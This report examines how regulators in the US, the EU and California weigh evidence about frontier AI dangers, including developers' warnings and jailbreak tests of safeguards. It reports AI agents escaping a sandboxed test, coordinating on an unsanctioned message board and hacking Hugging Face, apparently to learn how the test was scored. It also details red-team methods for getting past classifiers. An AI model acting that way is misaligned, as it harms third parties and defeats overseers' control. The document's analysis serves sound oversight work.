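A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld a parallel designation under a different statute. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority held that the Secretary was responsible for weighing the risks of new technology. One of the three judges dissented, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

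The finding that the designation was arbitrary would not help a company fighting an export letter, because that finding rests on the Administrative Procedure Act, but the constitutional findings might help. The California judge saw no urgency that excused the Pentagon from hearing Anthropic before acting. Commerce would have had a stronger claim of urgency in June, because Fable 5 was already public and researchers had just found a way past its safeguards.

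### Voluntary testing under the order of 2 June

Ten days before the letter, the White House released an executive order on AI innovation and security. It set up what Mayer Brown describes as voluntary cooperation between developers and the government on releasing frontier models. The order gives officials no power to hold a model back, so they have no standard of proof to meet under it.

The government can still get a restriction by asking for one. On 26 June another developer said that, at the government's request, it was releasing new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company called this a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a "repeatable process for future model releases". The government obtained this limited release without proving anything, when every developer could see what had happened to Anthropic.

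Cooperation did not protect Anthropic either, since the June letter came despite weeks of government testing before the launch.

### When a safety claim needs evidence

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. Under its long-standing policy on advertising, a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. If the company refers to a particular kind of support, for example by saying "tests show", it must have at least that support. Otherwise, the amount of evidence it needs depends on factors such as the harm a false claim would do, the cost of testing the claim, and what experts in the field would consider adequate.

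The company has to produce the evidence it relied on for its claim, and the FTC then has to prove that this evidence was inadequate. This division of the burden of proof suits AI safety claims because an outsider who doubts a developer's figure can rarely test it, but the FTC can ask to see the tests.

The FTC applied the rule to an AI product in 2025. Workado had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In *FTC Order Requires Workado to Back Up Artificial Intelligence Detection Claims* (2025), the agency alleged that the tool was only 53% accurate on general text in independent testing. According to the FTC, Workado had built the underlying model for academic writing. The company settled, so no court weighed the evidence.

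A developer could make the same mistake with safeguards. If Anthropic's tests of the technique in Amazon's report were sound, its 99% figure for that technique has a reasonable basis. But a company that advertised "blocks 99% of jailbreaks" would need results from a wide range of attacks, including ones its engineers had not prepared for.

The rule against deception covers only claims, so it does not apply to a developer that openly admits its model is dangerous. The FTC can also act against unfair practices, but it must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits do not outweigh it. A jailbreak report alone would rarely establish all three. If the FTC issues an order after a hearing, the company can appeal to a federal court, which accepts the agency's factual findings if substantial evidence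 supports them.

### The European Union's steps

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a full procedure for moving from suspicion to restriction. Articles 90 to 94 cover general-purpose models, and the Commission enforces them through its AI Office.

When the scientific panel sends an alert under Article 90, it must describe the facts and give its reasons. Even without an alert, the Commission can use Article 91 to request documents and any further information it needs to check whether a developer is complying with the Act. It must state the request's legal basis and purpose, but it doesn't have to suspect a violation.

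Article 92, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, lets the AI Office conduct its own evaluation of a model when the developer's information is insufficient to assess compliance, or when the office wants to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. These powers address one of the main problems in the Fable 5 case, where officials relied on a report from Amazon, an interested party.

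Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission must have a "serious and substantiated concern" before it asks a developer to reduce a risk. The Act does not define this phrase, and no court has interpreted it.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures* reproduces the power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model as a separate point, which does not mention a serious and substantiated concern. The only stated condition is that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the Act sets a clearer evidentiary test for asking a developer to improve its safeguards than for removing its model from the market. EU courts would probably not accept that result, because EU law generally requires measures to be proportionate, and a recall needs more justification than a request for better safeguards.

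Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may start a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Anthropic and the US government reached a similar agreement in June, but only after the models had gone offline.

Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights in the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. The authority must state the exact grounds for its decision and normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond. It can act faster in urgent cases, but must hear the developer as soon as possible afterwards. Developers can challenge decisions in the EU's courts.

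Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that neither the Act nor its accompanying guidance specifies how much a company must reduce a risk or how to measure the reduction. Even if an evaluation established precisely how often a safeguard fails, the Commission and the developer could still disagree about whether that is too often.

### The planned EU cases against OpenAI and Anthropic

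The Commission may soon have to apply these rules in the first cases under the Act's provisions for general-purpose models. Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that the Commission's decision on formal proceedings may be delayed until January.

During cybersecurity tests in July, OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. They then used a previously unreported flaw to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". In August, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.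 Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the test was scored.

Anthropic disclosed similar escapes. Across both companies, the agents hacked Hugging Face and three other firms, according to Stanciuc.

Both companies reported the basic facts, so these are not in much dispute. The legal argument is about whether the Act applies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers such tests. The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before its release, but not "testing in real world conditions". It also requires developers of the riskiest models to manage systemic risks that stem from development as well as use.

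The escapes are hard to call real-world testing, because the companies never meant to test their agents on other people's computers. Yet it would be odd if the duty to manage risks from development stopped applying in the one place where development had demonstrably gone wrong. Whether the duty applies may depend on whether the models were already on the market.

The timing of OpenAI's break-in should be less of an obstacle. It happened shortly before the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, but the Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025. To fine a company, the Commission would have to show that the company broke those duties intentionally or negligently.

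### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. The largest developers must also publish a safety framework and must not misstate whether they follow it. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

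A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. A chief executive who says his company's safeguards are unbreakable, and believes it, has acted in good faith, but the statement is not reasonable if the company's own testers broke them the week before. The attorney general would therefore need internal records, mainly test results and messages that show what the company knew when it made the statement.

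The definition of catastrophic risk greatly narrows the law. It covers foreseeable risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, including those that involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that escapes its developer's control. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. An attack in which a criminal jailbreaks a model and directs it against a hospital would mostly not meet that condition, so the law would hardly cover a developer's false statement about the kind of jailbreak Amazon reported.

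SB 53 also sets its own baseline. It disregards information that a model provides if the information is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer could therefore defend itself by pointing to a textbook that contains the information, but not by arguing, as Anthropic did in June, that rival models gave the same answers.

Developers have to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over the model counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not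 happen in a test designed to provoke it. It is debatable whether the Hugging Face break-in meets any of these definitions, although a regulator would want to hear about such an event.

New York's RAISE Act will take effect in January 2027 and will require large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Just Security notes that neither state's law lets a regulator stop a company from releasing a model.

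### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). California didn't need the power to halt releases to bring this suit.

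A case based on this attack is easier to support with evidence than a prediction that a model might cause harm, because the attack happened, its target is known, and METR has published an independent account of how the agents behaved. The state does not have to argue about what a hypothetical attacker could have done with another tool.

Foreseeability will be harder to establish. METR's findings describe what the agents did in July, but the state has to show what OpenAI should have expected before then. Earlier escapes, warnings from staff or known weaknesses in the test environment would be strong evidence. When OpenAI called the event a "warning shot", it conceded that the danger is serious but also implied that it had not received a clear warning before.

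These are allegations, and in a civil case the state would normally have to show that they are more likely true than not. OpenAI can demand the state's evidence and answer it before a judge rules, an opportunity Anthropic did not have before it lost two products in June.

### The powers compared

| Power | What the authority needs | Who carries the burden | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| US "is informed" letter | An "unacceptable risk" of military-intelligence use | The company, which must apply for a licence against a presumption of denial | Mainly claims that Commerce violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers |
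| US order of 2 June | The developer's agreement | Neither side | Little to review, since testing is voluntary |
| FTC rule on claims | An objective claim without a reasonable basis | The company produces its evidence, and the FTC proves it inadequate | Federal courts |
| EU information request or evaluation | A need to check compliance or, for an evaluation, to investigate a systemic risk | The developer must supply information and access | EU courts |
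| EU demand to reduce a risk | A "serious and substantiated concern" after an evaluation | The Commission | A hearing, then EU courts |
| EU restriction or recall | A "necessary and appropriate" measure | The Commission | A hearing, then EU courts |
| California's SB 53 | A materially false or misleading statement, or a breach of another duty such as incident reporting | The attorney general, though the developer would probably have to prove good faith and reasonableness | State courts |

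## How much weight does a developer's own warning deserve?

Developers usually learn of a dangerous capability before anyone else does, so their warnings are often the first evidence a regulator gets.

One way to read a developer's warning is as an admission. Courts give extra weight to statements against interest, on the theory that people rarely say things that damage themselves unless they believe them. A company that calls its own product dangerous invites regulation, frightens some customers and gives evidence to anyone who later sues it. It also knows the product better than any outsider.

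A developer's warning can also be read as advertising. Calling a model too dangerous to release implies that it is more powerful than anything competitors sell. A company that convinces politicians of the danger may also get rules that large developers can afford to follow and small ones can't.

A developer's warning can be both sincere and meant to attract publicity. Neither motive settles whether the warning is accurate, because a company can be sincerely mistaken about its model or seek publicity by warning of a real risk.

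### Telling an admission from an advertisement

Four questions help a regulator decide how much credit to give:

- What did the warning cost the developer? Giving up sales is more convincing than giving an interview.
- Does it contain anything specific enough to be wrong? "This model found a flaw in this program" can fail a check, while "this model could change the world" cannot.
- Has anyone outside the company confirmed it, and on whose terms?
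- Does the company say the same thing when the opposite would suit it better?

OpenAI's early warning about GPT-2 did poorly on the first two. In February 2019 it announced the model, which wrote passable text, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. OpenAI sold no products at the time, so the delay cost it little money. The warning also depended on how other people would use the model, which nobody could test in advance. This doesn't show that OpenAI was insincere, but a regulator could have done very little with the warning.

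### What Anthropic claimed about Mythos

Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview, published on 7 April 2026, was much more specific. *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same capability soon and said the consequences for public safety and national security could be severe.

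A technical post published the same day is more useful as evidence. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe how they and other Anthropic staff tested the model. They put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet, asked the model to find a vulnerability, and let it read, run and debug the code on its own. Another copy of the model then judged whether each reported flaw was real and worth attention.

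Anthropic also compared Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6, its best public model at the time, on flaws in Firefox that Mozilla had since fixed. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

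Outsiders could check some of this immediately. The maintainers of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had already patched a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. But over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic couldn't responsibly describe them. For some, it published the cryptographic hash of a document, which works like a fingerprint. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw, and anyone can then check that it matches the hash. The deadline for flaws it had reported before the announcement passed in August. A matching hash proves that Anthropic had the document in April, but not that the flaw is serious.

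The evidence that the flaws are serious is weaker. Security contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues reason that, if that rate holds for the remaining reports, the model had found over a thousand more critical flaws. But Anthropic sent its contractors the flaws it had ranked highest, so the sample may be a poor guide to the rest.

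The two documents also differ in tone. The announcement presents a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, as one of three featured examples, and says that automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the flaw. Only the technical post mentions that the flaw is not critical and would be hard to exploit. A regulator who read only the announcement would somewhat overestimate the danger.

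### What it cost to hold the model back

Anthropic gave access to eleven partner organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It had no plans to sell the model to the general public.

This was a real sacrifice, but its size is hard to judge. Credits cost a company less than their face value, and the recipients included some of the world's largest buyers of AI. Once the credits ran out, recipients would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) sent to the model and $125 per million it generated. Anthropic may also have had too few chips to serve everyone, in which case it gave up less by withholding the model. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, note that officials cited limited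 computing power when reportedly stalling a wider rollout.

### What outsiders found

The best outside check, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete any of these exercises before April 2025.

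The institute also ran Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. It was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed "Cooling Tower", a second simulation focused on industrial systems. A month later, a newer version finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

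These results support the warning, within limits that the institute states. Its simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model paid no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers had told the model to attack and given it access to the network. They concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but they could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

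The improvement over Opus 4.6 also looks more modest in the institute's tests than in Anthropic's Firefox test. Mythos Preview had improved most at writing exploits, and Anthropic naturally presented that skill first. The institute did not test the claim about unknown flaws in every major operating system. Patches from software maintainers are better evidence for that claim, but they cover only a small part of what Anthropic said it had found.

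Other companies acted as though the warning was true. According to Leicht and Phillips-Robins, firms with early access told the administration that the model could undermine the security of critical infrastructure. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a similar model for release to only a small set of companies. This is some evidence that other companies shared the concern, though a rival might also restrict a release to copy successful marketing.

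Sceptics disputed how special the model was. The AI security company Aisle claimed that smaller, cheaper models could replicate much of the analysis, according to Telecomlive's *Meta’s most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun*. This claim matters less if somebody first showed Aisle's models the faulty code, which is a far easier task than searching whole programs. The security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted in Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic ‘Fable’ saga proves* (2026), called Fable an incremental improvement. He argued that other models could do similar things with better supporting software, and that Anthropic's main rivals were only months behind.

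Schneier makes a good argument against treating Mythos as unique, but that does not make the model any safer. For a regulator, the argument mostly affects timing, because restricting one model helps only for the months its competitors need to catch up.

### The charge of fear-mongering

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has been the most prominent critic of Anthropic's warnings. In late 2025 the company reported that attackers had used AI to run a hacking campaign with almost no human oversight. LeCun responded by accusing it of using questionable studies to frighten politicians into regulating open models out of existence, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. In April he called the Mythos drama "BS from self-delusion". After the June order he blamed Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering" and wrote that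 "one reaps what one sows", Just Security reports.

LeCun accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, which is a strategy, and of self-delusion, which means that it believes what it says and is wrong. UK AISI's results count against the charge of self-delusion, at least for hacking. They have no bearing on the charge of regulatory capture, because an accurate warning can still serve a strategy. LeCun also has interests of his own. He champions open models and runs a company, AMI Labs, that raised €1 billion this year. He did not think the warnings justified the order. TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) quotes him comparing the order to a ban on the printing press.

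The analyst Ben Thompson offers a more persuasive account in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*. He thinks Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe in the danger, and that this belief keeps leading them to policies that happen to be good for business. He cites Anthropic's 30-day retention of customers' data as a defence against jailbreaks, and expects the company to be tempted to train on that data eventually. If he is right, investigators won't find emails that reveal a cynical motive, and regulators would do better to check whether the company's safety claims are true than to guess why it makes them.

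A developer's call for regulation doesn't show whether its warnings are sincere or self-serving either. On 10 June, two days before the government's letter, Amodei called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party for risks including cyberattacks and biological weapons. Such a law would bind Anthropic, which suggests sincerity, but it would also burden smaller rivals more, as a critic would expect of a self-serving proposal. A proposal that hurt Anthropic more than its competitors would be stronger evidence of good faith.

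### Did the warnings justify the June order?

Much of the case for the order, which David Sacks defended in public, rests on Anthropic's own statements. If the company believes that misuse of a Mythos-class model could be a disaster for national security, it can hardly expect officials to be unconcerned when somebody gets past the safeguards. Thompson puts the sceptic's version as a question: why fight the government for doing "exactly what you claim to want"?

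Sacks's support for this argument is awkward because he had earlier accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". If the warnings were propaganda, they are poor grounds for an export control. He can fairly answer that Mythos changed his mind, since he has also said that its cyber risks were "more on the real side".

Anthropic replies that it had warned about a different risk. Its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), says that Fable 5's capabilities could cause serious damage "without safeguards", and then describes the safeguards. Such a warning is not an admission that the safeguards are failing.

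This reply is correct but incomplete. A warning about an unprotected model is evidence of what the model can do, and so of how bad a complete failure of the safeguards would be, but it is almost no evidence of how likely such a failure is. To restrict Fable 5, officials needed separate evidence about its safeguards, and Amazon's report was the only such evidence they are known to have had. But the warning does affect how much of that evidence they should have demanded, because a small flaw in the safeguards on a very dangerous model deserves a faster response than the same flaw in the safeguards on a weak one.

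The reply is less helpful for Mythos 5, which the order also covered, because that version has fewer safeguards and the warning applied to it more directly.

Anthropic's own statements are also in some tension. In April it benefited from the model looking exceptional, and in June from the output in Amazon's report looking ordinary. Both descriptions can be true, because finding a flaw that experts missed for 27 years is much harder than finding one planted for a test. The April announcement also said Anthropic hoped to release Mythos-class models widely once it had better safeguards, so the release of Fable 5 was not a reversal, though it came sooner than most readers would have expected from the announcement's tone.

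### "We cannot rule it out"

A developer's warning does not always mean that it has found a danger. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against its use for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The company had not established that the model was capable enough to need them, but said that, unlike with earlier models, it could not rule this out. According to gentic.news, it also applied the protections for its higher biology threshold to Mythos 5, even though it had concluded that the model fell short of that threshold.

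When a developer says it "cannot rule out" a danger, it means that its tests haven't excluded it. That can be true whether the chance that the model is dangerous is 2% or 60%. The statement therefore justifies asking which tests the company ran, what result would have ruled the danger out, and how likely the company thinks the danger is. Establishing whether the model is dangerous requires evidence about what people can actually do with it, such as trials with novices.

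Precautions also change as developers learn more. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with very broad blocks on biology, then in August cut the number of blocked requests by about 85% because so many had been harmless. It still blocked areas such as virology and toxicology (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). A regulator who had treated the original June blocks as an admission of what was dangerous might have made them permanent.

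### When the developer says a model is safe

A developer's reassurances deserve more suspicion than its warnings, because reassurance nearly always suits the company that gives it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can give meaningful help to someone with a basic technical background who wants to make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it can functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In November Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had reached only CB-1.

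Part of its evidence came from exercises in which participants planned difficult projects with the model's help, one of them involving bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders found that the model cited literature of little relevance and overrated the novelty of small changes to existing work. But they estimated that reproducing the plans without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released in September. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in the allotted 16 hours without the model.

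The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model had probably not crossed the higher threshold, but objects that Anthropic never said what number would have changed its mind. As he describes it, each model scores moderately better than the last and somebody decides that this is not yet enough. He doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in advance. This is a serious weakness in the evidence, because a regulator can't tell whether a model passed a test if the company chooses the pass mark after seeing the score. Anthropic also sets the thresholds, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to those for novel weapons and automated AI research.

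A developer's reassurances can also be sincere but wrong. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed for eleven months. Anthropic then raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, but only to "low".

### A reassurance that outsiders checked

Anthropic's statements about automated AI research show what an outside reviewer can add. The company tracks whether AI is speeding up its own research, because models that help build their successors could leave overseers too little time to react. In its public report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up but said it was less than twofold.

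METR had access to a private version of the same report and found its wording less certain than the public version's. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and that the private text added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

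Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, again reported no sustained doubling of the pace of progress attributable to AI. Six weeks later METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, although anything from 1.3 to three times would not have surprised it. METR attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI. By those figures, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one, so Anthropic's September statement may have been literally true, but it gave readers little idea of how close the company was to a doubling.

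Outside review of this kind has limits, because Anthropic controls what METR may publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary of METR's pre-release test of Mythos 5.2 (METR, 2026). It could have vetoed a third METR review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but it removed nothing. METR deserves credit for disclosing these terms, and its willingness to contradict Anthropic in print is a good sign, but a regulator with legal powers should still ask for the redacted pages.

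### Does acting on warnings discourage candour?

Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that the June order could discourage other companies from warning the government. Suppose a developer notices dangerous biological capabilities in its next model, and no law requires it to report them. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, its executives "might think twice" about volunteering the information, and officials would lose time to prepare defences. Regulators would end up restricting companies that disclose dangers while overlooking those that don't.

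No one has shown that this has happened. Anthropic published its August report two months after the order, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* found alarming information in it that the company did not have to disclose. But Anthropic has built its reputation on such disclosures, so it would probably be the last developer to stop making them. A company with less to gain from looking careful might withhold its warnings, and outsiders would have trouble noticing.

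Regulators can't promise to ignore warnings either, because a developer could then protect any product by announcing that it was dangerous. American aviation has a workable compromise. Pilots can report their own mistakes to a programme run by NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally may not use those reports to punish them. The agency can still investigate the same event and act on what it finds independently, and the protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

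If this standard applied to AI, a developer's warning would be enough to start an inquiry, but the authority would have to run its own tests before using the warning to restrict the model. Such testing would have been practical in June because government testers had already worked on Fable 5 before its launch.

Voluntary disclosure matters less where the law requires it. *After Mythos*, by ARI, an advocacy group that favours AI regulation, calls Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos responsible but points out that little would compel the next developer to do the same. ARI wants developers to submit a safety case before release. This is a structured argument that sets out each safety claim with its evidence, assumptions and remaining doubts. Under such a rule, a company would gain nothing by staying silent about a danger, and officials could compare its warnings with those of its competitors.

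## What would show that a model's safeguards work?

When the US government restricted Fable 5 in June, Anthropic answered that red-teamers had attacked its safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, and that the safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any previously released model. Both claims may be true, but how much they prove depends on who the red-teamers were, what they had to work with, and what they were trying to make the model do.

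### Who attacked Fable 5

Most of the published detail is in the system card, a technical report that Anthropic issued with Fable 5. The company wrote offensive tasks, such as exploiting a vulnerability, building ransomware and breaking into a target system. It made them easy enough that its older models, Opus 4.6 and 4.7, could usually finish them. If Fable 5 failed a task, the likely reason was therefore its safeguards rather than a lack of skill.

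Several groups tried to get the model to do these or similar tasks. The two contests in the table are bug bounties, which pay outsiders for each flaw they find. Anthropic ran them with the security firm Gray Swan.

| Who attacked | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public contest | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for a single task |
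| Private contest | Fable 5 | 2,000 attempts | Nothing |
| UK AISI | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions, later some steps of longer attacks |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards | Two efforts of about five days each | One attack on Firefox and several simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | Classifiers of the same kind | About 20 hours | Nothing |
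| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of the tasks |

Anthropic does not break down its "thousands of hours", but the largest block it describes was spent attacking a different model, Opus 4.8, in a public contest. Opus 4.8 had the same classifier as Fable 5 but a slightly different detector in front of it. By Anthropic's estimates, the average attempt in that contest took 36 seconds. At that pace, the 2,000 attempts on Fable 5 in the private contest would have taken about 20 hours, though the vetted participants may well have worked more slowly.

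The participants had a good incentive because they earned money by succeeding, but their tools were poor. Unlike real attackers, they could not automate their attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked. Anthropic discloses these limits. It also moved the private contest to hourly pay, partly to keep participants interested, because people leave a contest that pays only for success when nobody succeeds.

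UK AISI's short test is more informative than either contest. Its red-teamers attacked the launch version and within a few hours had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about offensive cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. About two days later, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a whole one. The institute called these results interim and was still testing when Fable 5 launched. It also warned against comparing these times with those from its tests of other models, because it had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

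### What counts as universal

Whether UK AISI came close to a universal jailbreak depends on the definition. Anthropic's system card defines a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks most or all cyber tasks at once. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an automatic way of rewording any question so that the model answers as if it had no safeguards. A jailbreak that works on single questions but not on long tasks might meet the second definition but not the first. A regulator who hears "no universal jailbreak" should ask which definition the testers used.

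The list of harms that the safeguards are meant to stop matters just as much. Anthropic wants its cyber classifiers to stop uses such as penetration testing, exploit writing, ransomware and power grid sabotage. They don't cover ordinary fraud or the theft of cryptocurrency wallets, although other classifiers cover some of this. So a clean record in the cyber tests is no evidence that Fable 5 resists misuse by fraudsters.

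The list can also change. Fable 5.1, a later version, lets every user search source code for vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's system card for it. An official who counts every bypass as equally serious could restrict a model for something its developer later allows.

### Stronger than any before?

The best evidence for this claim comes from Anthropic's automated attacker, an Opus 4.7 model without safety training that tried to get several models to complete a set of tasks. It got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of them, Opus 4.8 to complete 57% and Fable 5 to complete 5%. The comparison is fair because every model faced the same attacker and tasks. But all the targets were Anthropic models, so the result can't show that Fable 5 had better safeguards than another developer's model, such as GPT-5.5.

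An outside partner, which Anthropic does not name, also found Fable 5 the most robust model it had tested. The model complied with none of the partner's harmful single requests, even when the partner added any of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. But UK AISI got harmful single requests past the same launch safeguards within hours, using a jailbreak its testers developed themselves. Developers prepare for published attacks, so a test made up of those attacks mostly measures how well the developer prepared for them.

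### What a run of failures proves

Suppose 300 independent attempts to get past a safeguard all fail. If each attempt had a chance *p* of success, the probability of 300 failures would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same upper limit. For the 2,000 failures in the private contest, this rule gives an upper limit of 0.15%.

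A safeguard that blocks most attacks protects less than it seems to, because attackers can try again. If it blocks 99% of attempts, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If it blocks 99.9%, the chance is about 10%.

Fable 5's safeguards achieved a similar rate on ExploitBench, a set of exercises in attacking the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. They flagged 407 of 410 runs, or 99.3%. The exercises include no attempts to evade the safeguards, so the rate would presumably be lower when users try to evade them. The safeguards also took 27 turns on average to flag a run, and a regulator would want to know what the model had produced by then.

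### Why attackers don't behave like dice

These calculations are valid only if each attempt is independent of the others. Attackers learn from refusals, so their later attempts are usually better, and people share what works. A 99% block rate could mean that every attempt has a 1% chance of success, or that 99 techniques always fail and one always succeeds. In the second case, anyone who learns the working technique succeeds on the first try. Anthropic gave a 99% figure for the technique in Amazon's report but has not said whether the remaining cases are random or have something in common that an attacker could exploit.

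The calculation is also less reassuring when the attempts are not independent, because a tester learns little more from three hundred variations on one ineffective attack than from the first. The 95% confidence also applies only to attempts like those in the test, and testers cannot randomly sample attacks that criminals have yet to invent.

The simple sums are too pessimistic in one respect, because a serious cyberattack takes many steps and the safeguards can interrupt each one. An attacker with a 90% chance of getting each step past them would complete 20 steps in a row only 12% of the time. This may partly explain why UK AISI quickly got single answers from Fable 5 but not whole attacks.

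### How bans and monitoring change the sum

Account bans increase the effort each attempt takes. Suppose a developer closes an account after five blocked attempts and each attempt has a 1% chance of success. An attacker then has about a 5% chance of succeeding with one account, and needs 20 accounts to make 100 attempts. If the developer checks identities, the attacker may need days of work or a forged document to open each new account.

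Monitoring can catch an attempt that has already succeeded. If it stops four out of five successes before they do any harm, the 63% above falls to about 18%. This assumes that the monitor and the classifier make unrelated mistakes, but a wording that gets past one AI system may well get past another trained on similar examples. Monitoring also helps much less when the attacker needs only one answer, because the developer can ban him afterwards but can't take the answer back.

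The robustness tests in Anthropic's system card measured whether attacks got through, but not how soon monitoring or a ban would have stopped the attacker. The company's defence of Fable 5 relies heavily on monitoring and bans.

### The safety margin and its price

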